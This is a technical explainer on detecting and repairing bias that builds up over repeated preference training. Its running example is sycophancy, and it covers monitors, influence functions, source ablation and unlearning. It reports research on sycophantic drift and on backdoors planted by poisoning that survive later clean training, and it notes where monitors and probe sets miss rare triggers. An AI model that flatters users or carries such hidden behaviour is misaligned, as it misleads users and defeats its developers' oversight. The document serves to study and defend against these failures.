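If raters come in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, labels from 1,000 raters carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. The share of raters who prefer agreement would then have a standard error of 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, and ordinary differences between groups could easily look like a trend. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters, so a developer should estimate it by comparing groups.

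Regressions also become less informative as a bias grows. If a model agrees with the user 10% of the time, two of its answers to the same prompt will differ in agreement on 18% of prompts. If it agrees 99% of the time, they will differ on only 2%. Raters then have few chances to express a preference for agreement, so the regression may not detect one even though the model has become extremely sycophantic. A developer can avoid this by including some answers from the original model in the comparisons.

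### Comparison with a trusted panel

A regression can show that raters favour agreement, but not whether they are wrong to do so. To check this, the developer can have a separate panel judge some of the same pairs without seeing the raters' choices. The panel might consist of experts with plenty of time and access to sources.

Only mixed pairs help to measure a bias towards agreement, and they make up a tenth of the data in this example, so a panel that judges only mixed pairs collects ten times as much useful data as one that judges pairs drawn at random. As calculated earlier, about 200 expert judgements are usually enough to detect a bias if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. At 50 judgements a week, that takes four weeks. But if raters choose it only 52.7% of the time, the panel needs about 2,700 judgements, which takes more than a year. A panel is therefore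 good for deciding whether a strong preference is a mistake, but too slow to be the main way to detect a weak one.

The standards of the panel and the raters can also drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. Ordinary attention checks may miss this drift. In the image-labelling data used in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), 18 annotators lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. At least two annotators whose accuracy changed gradually still passed their attention checks.

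A suitable calibration task for preference data is to keep a few hundred old pairs and have current raters judge some of them every month. The pairs never change, so a lasting change in the judgements must come from the raters, their instructions or their working conditions.

### Describing in words what the feedback rewards

A regression on length and agreement covers only features that the developer has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself:

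1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that explains complex data with a few active features at a time, learns 32 features from these differences. About four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method keeps it only if the results match the feature significantly better than chance.
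4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature affects the choice of answer, after adjusting for length.

The first three steps identify what a dataset can measure, and they don't use the labels. Raters can't express a preference about something that never differs between two answers. The fourth step finds what the raters preferred.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. It found large preferences that a developer might not have expected:

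| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena votes | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
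| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 points |

On LMArena, the refusals that lost were often correct refusals of toxic requests. To check whether this feature affected training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities didn't measurably change. This is good evidence that the description identified a real influence on training.

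The features can leave out much of what predicts the labels. On average, they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness, and their main version used only the answers, not the prompts. In the running example, the method might therefore find that raters like answers that affirm the user, but it would probably not distinguish agreement with a true claim from agreement with a false one.

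*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead has a language model read preference pairs and propose written principles that would explain the choices. Movva and colleagues compared ten of their own features with ten of these principles on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not include LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But some principles added information when both sets were in the same regression, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

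Neither method was designed to follow a dataset over time. If a developer learned new features every week, it would be hard to tell a change in preferences from a change in the features. Keeping the first week's features makes the weeks comparable but can miss anything new. The developer could track the old features every week and learn a fresh set every few months to look for new ones. Using more features also helps with rare subjects. On Community Alignment, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number that were distinct and well described from 24 to 72.

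### Distance from the original model

The KL divergence between the current model and the original measures change in any direction, so the developer doesn't have to name a bias first. To estimate it, the developer samples answers from the current policy $\pi_t$ and averages how much more likely each is than under the original $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

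A small distance on a group of prompts rules out a large change in any behaviour on those prompts, including biases that nobody has thought of. By the inequality between KL divergence and total variation mentioned earlier, an average divergence of 0.01 means that the frequency of any behaviour can have changed by at most about 7 percentage points.

Models that have gone through several rounds are rarely that close to the original. If training changes the wording of a 200-token answer by a divergence of 0.01 at each token, the total is 2, which is too large for the inequality to rule anything out. The rise in agreement from 10% to 17.5% would add only about 0.03 to the total, so harmless changes in style would hide it.

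The distance is more useful for deciding where to look. A developer can calculate it for each topic and have people read the answers on topics where the model has moved furthest. A developer can also examine the model's internal activity to infer what it has learned. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trains probes, small predictors that read this activity, to estimate the feedback signal that a tuned model has learned, and compares the estimates with the true feedback.

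### Disagreement with an older reward model

A reward model trained on early feedback preserves the preferences of that time. The developer can freeze it, train another on recent feedback, and have both score the same pairs. Suppose the old model gives no bonus for agreement and the new one gives 0.405. If the other quality differences between answers in mixed pairs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the models will disagree on about 16% of these pairs, and the new model will prefer the agreeing answer each time. Random training errors would cause disagreements in both directions, so the developer should check which answers the new model favors as well as how often the models disagree.

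This resembles an older technique called paired learners, which Sethi and Kantardzic describe. It compares a stable learner trained on all past data with a reactive learner trained only on recent data, and raises an alarm when they disagree too often. It then replaces the stable learner with the reactive one. This is sensible when the right answers have really changed, but with biased feedback it would discard the only record of the earlier preferences.

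Disagreement can also rise because the old reward model judges new kinds of answers badly. As noted earlier, Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on answers from later models. A developer could check for this by having the trusted panel judge a sample of the disagreements. If raters already had the bias when the developer trained the older model, that model will share it and the comparison won't reveal it.

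### False alarms when many measures are watched

A developer who follows one measure with CUSUM at the settings above can expect a false alarm about every 18 years. With 100 independent measures, there will be a false alarm about every nine weeks. Simple weekly tests of the same 100 measures at the 5% level would give about five false alarms a week.

Raising the threshold to about 9.6 would bring the rate for all 100 measures together back to one false alarm in 18 years, but the average delay in detecting a one-point rise would grow from 17 to 36 weeks. A better option is to keep the lower threshold and run a second test after the first alarm. The developer could collect 10,000 answers to new prompts from both the current and the original model. A one-point rise would then be about 2.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a rise that large only about 1% of the time.

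False alarms do harm beyond the extra work they create. Sethi and Kantardzic, writing about security systems, warn that experts lose confidence in a system that is often wrong. An attacker can also exploit an overly sensitive system by triggering alarms that waste the experts' time.

Watching fewer measures reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a bias. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by changing which features are monitored as data comes in. Ordinarily that would make false alarms more likely, since a search through enough features will find one that seems to have changed. The method avoids this by fixing each guess about what has changed before looking at the next observation.

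The procedure works like a series of bets. Before observation $X_t$ arrives, the monitor chooses a function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after a change, and a stake $\lambda_t$. The return is the function's value on the new observation minus its average over a calibration set of $m$ earlier observations $Z_i$:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

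If nothing has changed, no choice of function increases the wealth $M_t$ on average, so growing wealth is evidence of a change. If the alarm goes off when wealth reaches $A$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $A$ observations, provided the calibration set is large enough. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, 30 calibration examples were enough.

Suppose the monitor bets half its wealth that answers now agree with false claims more than 10% of the time. Each agreeing answer multiplies its wealth by 1.45, and each correction multiplies it by 0.95. At a rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 1. At 17.5%, wealth tends to grow by about 2.3% per answer. A developer who checks 10,000 answers a week and accepts one false alarm a year would set $A$ at 520,000. Because the monitor also receives one new unit of wealth before each answer, it would reach $A$ after roughly 400 answers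 at the 17.5% rate. With a stake this large, though, wealth tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 12%, so detecting smaller changes requires smaller stakes. The stake plays much the same role as CUSUM's allowance.

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive monitors, some of which learned their functions from text embeddings while others used concepts proposed by a language model. On three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms. The concept-based monitors were fastest when a change affected only a few describable features. Such a monitor would suit a developer who doesn't know which bias to expect. However, the theory assumes one sudden change, and a bias in repeated training may grow slowly.

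### Telling bias from a real change in what users want

A rising preference for some feature may mean that what users want has changed. They might prefer shorter answers because more of them now use phones, and a developer who treated this change as a bias would make the product worse.

A change in the mix of prompts can look like a slow bias in the raters. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 70% of the time in conversations about personal problems and 50% of the time in factual ones. If the share of personal conversations rises from 20% to 40%, the overall preference for agreement rises from 54% to 58%, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend adjusting for topic, model version and changes to the raters' instructions before treating drift as a sign of bias. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, their explanation that stressed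 raters cause it becomes less likely.

The old pairs kept for calibration help to separate the remaining explanations:

| Observation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Current raters judge the old pairs as before | The prompts or the model's answers have changed |
| Only one company's raters judge the old pairs differently | Working conditions, training or coordination at that company |
| Judgements change in the week that new instructions arrive | The instructions |
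| Several separately recruited groups change without new instructions | A real change in preferences, or a bias that all the groups share |

Reading some of the pairs can prevent mistakes in interpreting a regression. Movva and colleagues found that the losing answers in Community Alignment often brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, for example in reply to a request for elegant outfits. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance rather than environmentalism itself, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Someone who saw only the regression figures might conclude that they disliked environmentalism.

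Some changes may not reflect any preference, since Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. Repeated judgements of the old pairs show how much inconsistency to expect.

If every group's preferences have changed in the same way, statistics can't show whether the new preference is a mistake. The developer can check factual claims against an outside standard, because their truth doesn't depend on what users want to hear. The developer could also tell people that a claim is false and ask them to choose again. If most then choose the correction, they had wanted accurate information and misjudged which answer gave it. If they still prefer the answer that agrees with the false claim, the developer has to make a policy decision about whether the product should provide it.

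### How well such monitoring has worked

No published study appears to have run these alarms over successive rounds of preference training. Evidence on detecting change comes from related problems and is mixed.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM and a related method to find when a language model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences during pretraining. Researchers can therefore apply such methods to a series of model versions, but the paper searched the complete record afterwards, which is easier than detecting a change soon after it begins.

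*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports more discouraging results on detecting drift within long conversations. The detection rules were developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations within 33 turns on Llama-3 70B, and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on a different measure flagged 11 of the drifting conversations on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but also 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 in which nothing had changed. Successive versions of one assistant are more alike than these models, so the rules might keep working for longer in repeated fine-tuning. A developer should still test the alarm by adding a known bias to a copy of the feedback, training on it, and checking how long the alarm takes to go off.

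### What stays hidden

A fixed baseline can reveal only what has changed. If biased feedback had already made the original model agree with false claims 10% of the time, comparing later models with it would not reveal that existing bias.

A developer also needs a separate set of probe prompts for each subject that someone might want to attack. In the earlier example of a rarely mentioned product, a 500-prompt set with the usual mix of topics would contain only seven or eight prompts about the product. If an attack raised favourable mentions from 10% to 50% of answers to those prompts, the rate over the whole set would rise by 0.6 percentage points.

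Even prompts on the right subject are not enough to detect a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, a random set of 500 has a 0.5% chance of including it. Testing the model on the same prompts more often doesn't improve that chance. Checking the training data for unusual phrases is more promising, because the attacker has to put the trigger there.

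A probe set loses some of its value when developers use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains five equally good candidates each week and releases the one with the lowest measured agreement. Chance makes the winner look about 1.6 points better than it is, which hides roughly three weeks of drift. Fixing individual failures on the probe set reduces its value more, because the model can improve on those prompts without improving on others. The developer should therefore keep a second set that plays no part in training or in choosing what to release.

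A trusted panel can't reveal a bias that it shares with the raters. If both choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the difference between them is zero. The panel could share the raters' bias if it has the same background and instructions, or if it is a language model trained on similar feedback. Language models used as judges also have their own systematic biases, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* finds that sparse autoencoders can help identify them. Experts who check facts are less likely to share the raters' bias, but only on factual questions.

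As the GPT-4o update showed, approval tests can mislead a developer when they measure the same preference that corrupted the training. Suppose the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users has risen from 10% to 46%, as in the earlier example, and users prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. In a side-by-side test on prompts with false claims, the new model would win about 54% of comparisons if the answers were otherwise equal. The developer would record an improvement, and more votes would only make that result look more certain.

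## Finding the responsible feedback and undoing its effect

Suppose the alarm goes off in week 15 of the running example. The assistant agrees with 17.5% of the false claims in the probe set, up from 10% for the original model, and nobody knows which weekly version was the last good one. The developer has to protect users before knowing the cause, so the order of the response matters:

1. Stop the next update, for every model that trains on the same feedback.
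2. Restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. At this point it is better to go back too far than not far enough.
3. Isolate the suspect feedback. The developer keeps it out of training but doesn't delete it, because it is the evidence.
4. Find the cause.
5. Repair the model.
6. Test the repaired model before weekly updates resume.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows why the first step has to cover other models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "nerdy" personality, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training. GPT-5.5 kept the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction suppressing it to the prompt in Codex, its coding product.

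### What the developer must have stored

Most of this response is impossible without records from before the alarm:

- each week's policy, reward model and reference policy, along with the optimiser's running averages;
- the exact list of pairs used in each round, with the training settings and random seeds;
- for each pair, the account and company that supplied the label, the date, the version of the instructions, and the model that wrote each answer;
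- each version's answers to the probe set.

Saving 15 weekly versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes only 210 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Few outsiders can trace a problem to the responsible feedback, because developers rarely publish their post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, chose OLMo 2 because they considered the OLMo family the only recent, competitive open models with both published.

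### Dating the onset

The developer can run the probe set on every stored checkpoint to find out when the drift began. Suppose it really began in week 6 and then added 0.75 points a week. The table compares checkpoints with the original model, assuming that the developer collects the same number of answers from each:

| Checkpoint | True rate of agreement | Rise in standard errors, 500 answers | Rise in standard errors, 10,000 answers |
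|---|---|---|---|
| Week 5 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Week 7 | 11.5% | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Week 9 | 13% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Week 11 | 14.5% | 2.2 | 9.7 |
| Week 15 | 17.5% | 3.5 | 15.5 |

With 500 answers, the expected rise doesn't pass two standard errors until week 11. A developer who therefore restored the week 10 checkpoint would bring back a model that agrees with 13.75% of false claims, because the last good checkpoint comes well before the first clearly bad one.

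Fitting a line to all the checkpoints gives a better estimate. Suppose the original rate is known, the rate stays flat until the onset, and it then rises by $b$ a week for $n$ weeks. If each measurement has a standard error of $s$, the estimated onset has a standard error of about

$$\frac{s}{b}\sqrt{\frac{4n+2}{n(n-1)}}$$

With 500 answers per checkpoint, $s$ is about 1.5 points, which gives 1.4 weeks. The last clean checkpoint could then be anything from week 2 to week 8. With 10,000 answers per checkpoint, drawn from a larger set of similar prompts, the range shrinks to less than a week either side of week 5. That requires 150,000 answers in total, which takes little compute compared with training. Until those results arrive, the safe choice is to restore the week 2 checkpoint.

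A sudden change is much easier to trace to a training stage. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO, so the increase happened during DPO.

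Bad feedback can arrive before the model's behavior changes. If a developer reuses old comparisons, feedback from week 3 may still be affecting the model in week 6. The search for a cause should therefore start somewhat before the estimated date of the change.

### Estimating the effect of one pair

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had been absent, without retraining it. Let $\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ preference pairs, and let $f$ be the measure of interest, such as the average score bonus for agreement. Removing pair $i$ changes $f$ by about

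$$\Delta f_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

- $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's own loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, it equals $-\sigma(-m_i)\nabla m_i$, where $m_i$ is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. A pair that the reward model already predicts confidently has little influence.
- $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place. Its inverse gives a pair more influence where few other pairs constrain the same weights.
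- $\nabla f$ describes how the measure responds to a change in the weights.

In the earlier sycophancy example, raters picked the agreeing answer in 600 of 1,000 mixed pairs. Suppose the reward model has only one weight, the bonus for agreement, which is 0.405. The Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and a pair won by the agreeing answer has a gradient of −0.4. Removing one such pair should lower the bonus by 0.4 / (0.24 × 1,000), or 0.00167, which matches exact recalculation to three significant figures.

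Adding up such estimates is less accurate for a large group of pairs. Removing 200 of the pairs that favour agreement leaves 400 on each side, so the true bonus falls to zero. But the 200 estimates add up to only 0.33, which would leave a bonus of 0.07.

The errors are larger in a neural network. With 42 million weights, the Hessian has about 1.8 quadrillion entries, so software has to approximate its inverse. The derivation also assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, and *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) notes that large models rarely meet this condition. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that influence functions match real retraining poorly, partly because the formula starts the imagined retraining from the finished weights and partly because real training usually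 stops before the optimum.

Direct checks take a lot of compute, so researchers have mostly made them on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) validated influence scores by training 270 versions of a 67-million-parameter model with different groups of data removed. In a similar test on small GPT-2-type models, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that the highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property in question. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a pair, but it doesn't prove that the pair did harm.

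### Influence functions on human feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can find biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped either 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers or 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on each resulting set, then scored every pair by its estimated effect on the loss over a small set of trusted comparisons. For sycophancy, the trusted comparisons were 171 pairs in which a helpful, objective answer was preferred.

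A flipped pair had a worse influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods and 50% for guessing. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did.

When bad labels are rare, a result of 71% still produces a list of mostly good labels. If the scores follow normal distributions, a cutoff that catches 60% of the flipped pairs also flags about 30% of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be flipped. The share of bad labels can be much higher among the worst-scoring pairs. When the test for length bias was run on the original data, without added flips, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

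The trusted comparisons determine what the method can find. As few as 50 were enough for accurate detection, but using comparisons from a different dataset lowered bias detection to 62%. In the running example, the developer would need at least 50 comparisons in which a correction is preferred to agreement, on prompts like those in the weekly feedback.

The method requires a modest amount of computing. Min and colleagues compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs. Calculating the scores then took 92 seconds. At that rate, processing 15 weeks of feedback in the running example would take about 17 hours. However, the experiments measured reward models, and the policy is trained in a later stage. When training is repeated, an early pair can also affect the policy by changing the answers that later raters see, and the formula doesn't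 include this effect.

### Testing the suspects by retraining

Xiao and Aranguri ran a stronger test by removing suspect pairs and retraining the policy. After DPO, OLMo 2 had begun to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this fault in the DPO data, which had 378,341 pairs of answers from 20 language models, graded by GPT-4o.

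Their method compares internal activity instead of gradients. They ran harmful and harmless answers through the model from before DPO and took the average difference in its activity. They then ranked each training pair by how closely the difference between its winning and losing answers pointed the same way. The table gives the rate of harmful answers after they changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO:

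| How they chose the pairs | Pairs removed | Labels switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.6% | 7.6% | None |
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% | None |
| Gradient similarity, a simpler relative of influence functions | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| A language model's judgement of toxicity | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |
| Internal activity | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |

Switching labels worked best but lowered the score on school mathematics from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing pairs did not measurably lower that score. With only 3,000 pairs removed, gradient similarity and the language model's judgement both did better than the ranking by internal activity.

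The lowest rate, 1.2%, came from removing every pair in which either answer came from one of four suspect models. Xiao and Aranguri had tried several ways of choosing those models, and the other ways gave rates between 2.3% and 3.3%. Even so, removing whole sources did at least as well as most of the pair-by-pair changes, which is a good reason to record who or what produced each answer.

### Leaving out one source or one week

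A simpler method is to go back to the last clean checkpoint and retrain several times, leaving out a different source each time. Suppose five companies each supply 2,000 of the weekly comparisons, and raters at only one of them favour agreement. Leaving out that company keeps the assistant at 10%. Leaving out any other company worsens the drift, and the assistant ends at about 20%, because the biased raters now supply a quarter of the labels instead of a fifth. If all five companies share the bias equally, every run ends at about 17.5%.

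Each run repeats ten weeks of training, so five such runs, plus one with all the data and one with a random fifth removed, would take 70 weekly rounds of training. The last two runs show how much the result varies by chance and how much comes from having less data. Leaving out one week at a time is less informative here, because if the bias continued for ten weeks, removing one week lowers the final rate by only about 0.75 points, or 1.4 standard errors even with 10,000 answers per model.

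Training on one data source at a time can find the responsible feedback when ranking individual pairs fails. Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's ranking to remove up to 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's preference data, and the model stayed just as sycophantic. They then trained on each source separately. In one half of the data, a 32-billion-parameter model had written every preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model every rejected one. Training on that half alone produced 35% sycophancy, slightly more than training on the full dataset. The other half, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from many models, produced less than half of the original increase in sycophancy.

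No single pair of answers looked sycophantic. But the larger of the two models that wrote them was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and DPO trained OLMo 3 to imitate the difference. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels in that half of the preference data, sycophancy fell to 0.6%. Checking raters would not have revealed the cause, which was the choice of models.

Comparing sources is sometimes enough to find a lead without retraining. The nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI then compared the reward signals on answers with and without the creatures and found that the signal for this personality favoured answers with them in 76.2% of datasets.

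### Four ways to repair the model

| Repair | Cost in the running example | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to week 5 | Little computing, but ten weeks of improvements | Any bias that the week 5 model already had |
| Retrain from week 5 without the suspect data | Ten weekly training runs | The effects of bad pairs that nobody identified |
| Train the current model further on corrected pairs | About one weekly run, plus the work of correcting labels | Behaviour that training has suppressed but not removed |
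| Edit what the preference model has inferred | Human review, then at least one new run for the policy | Anything that the named features don't describe |

Returning to week 5 is only a temporary repair if the suspect feedback is used again in the next round. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats rollback followed by retraining on clean data as the exact repair, requiring work proportional to the amount of training since the attack. This produces the model that would have existed without the attack when the dataset is fixed, but not in repeated preference training, because the drifted model wrote many of the answers in later comparisons. Collecting new comparisons would fix this but takes weeks.

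Retraining also depends on finding the bad data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites evidence that poison left in the data can reintroduce the same behaviour. In the earlier example of a product with 50 honest comparisons, 100 hostile ones reversed the raters' preference. Removing 90 of those restores the right order, but leaves the score gap at 1.0 instead of 2.

Further training is the cheapest way to keep the recent improvements, but unbiased labels may not be enough to undo the effect of the bad feedback. Suppose that $\beta$ is 2, the current model becomes the reference, and careful raters have no preference between agreeing and correcting answers. Both kinds of answer then get equal scores, and the rate of agreeing answers stays at 17.5%. To bring it back to 10% in one round, raters would have to prefer the correcting answer in about 78% of the pairs that contain one of each.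 Using the original model as the reference would bring the rate back to 10% with neutral labels, but it would also weaken other improvements.

Faster methods reverse the original training by increasing the loss on the bad examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) did this to a summarisation model and estimates that it takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for about 1,000 poisoned examples. Results vary widely. *MUBox* (2025) found that two methods preserved the general performance of image classifiers trained with flipped labels but left almost all of the wrong labels in place.

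Behaviour that seems to be gone can also return. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several methods, including DPO, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget certain facts, until it answered none of the test questions correctly. After further training on 1,000 ordinary examples, most of the resulting models recovered some of those facts. The test concerned factual knowledge, so a habit such as agreeing with users might not return in the same way.

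### Editing a preference model in words

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a preference model directly. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in a set of examples, and the method condenses them into 10 to 15 named features, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". It fits a preference model on those features. After each choice, a person sees what the model would infer, for example that they like emotional films, and can remove or change it. The edits become a target $\bar\theta$ for the model's weights:

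$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log \sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t\cdot\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options on the named features, $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the edits count.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Compared with the same model without edits, removing wrong inferences raised accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points for dilemmas but not for films. Choosing a new strength for each inference added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People preferred the edited description of their tastes in every case, even when it predicted their choices no better, so approval of an edit doesn't prove it is correct.

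A developer might use the same idea to find a learned preference for agreement and set it to zero. Nobody appears to have tried this on a poisoned reward model, and in the published version an edit has little effect when the dataset is large. Suppose $\mu$ is 2, $\lambda$ is negligible, and the agreement bonus is 0.405 before the developer sets its target to zero. With 20 mixed pairs the bonus falls to 0.29, but with 1,000 it falls only to 0.402. The developer would have to fix the weight itself at zero instead. The named features also captured only 6% of the variation between language model answers, so many faults would have no named feature to edit.

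### Whether poisoned behaviour survives clean training

A developer might hope that ordinary updates will eventually remove the problem. The evidence depends heavily on when the behaviour entered the model:

| Stage at which the behaviour entered | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 4-billion-parameter model | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | One backdoor at 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the three stages; another at 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% |
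| Supervised fine-tuning, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | 20% and 7%, down from 100% |
| The same two models | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 20% and 8% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on the same task | Under 5% for simple triggers |
| DPO, unintended sycophancy in OLMo 3 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | About the same as before |

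The pretraining figures come from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which counts a success if any of 32 attempts produced the planted behaviour. They therefore overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

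The 7- and 30-billion-parameter results come from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. When the attacker prepared the 7-billion-parameter model to resist later training, the attack's success rate was still 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the source of the results for the smallest models, also found that triggers designed to last survived clean training.

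One likely reason reinforcement learning removes so little is that it can only discourage behaviour the model produces. Zhan and colleagues' models never showed the planted behaviour on 100 prompts without the trigger, so training on ordinary prompts had nothing to correct. Zhan and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a backdoor that inserted insecure code stayed active through PPO training with a preference model.

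None of these experiments planted a backdoor through preference labels, so they are indirect evidence about poisoned feedback. A visible habit should be easier to train away than a backdoor because honest raters can see it and rate it down. OLMo 3's sycophancy persisted through later training, but that training rewarded correct solutions to tasks and probably rarely penalised agreement.

### Testing again

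The developer should compare the repaired model with the original baseline of 10%, using enough answers to detect a rise of one percentage point. The test prompts should be ones that were not used to find the cause or choose the repair. The test should also measure the answers' length, stated confidence and accuracy, in case the repair strengthened another bias.

General benchmarks can't show that a backdoor is gone. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A developer who has found a suspected trigger in the data should include it when testing for the backdoor.

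A good final check is to train a copy of the repaired model for another round on ordinary, trusted feedback and measure agreement again. If agreement returns to 12% or 13%, the repair only suppressed the habit, and the developer should retrain from an earlier checkpoint.
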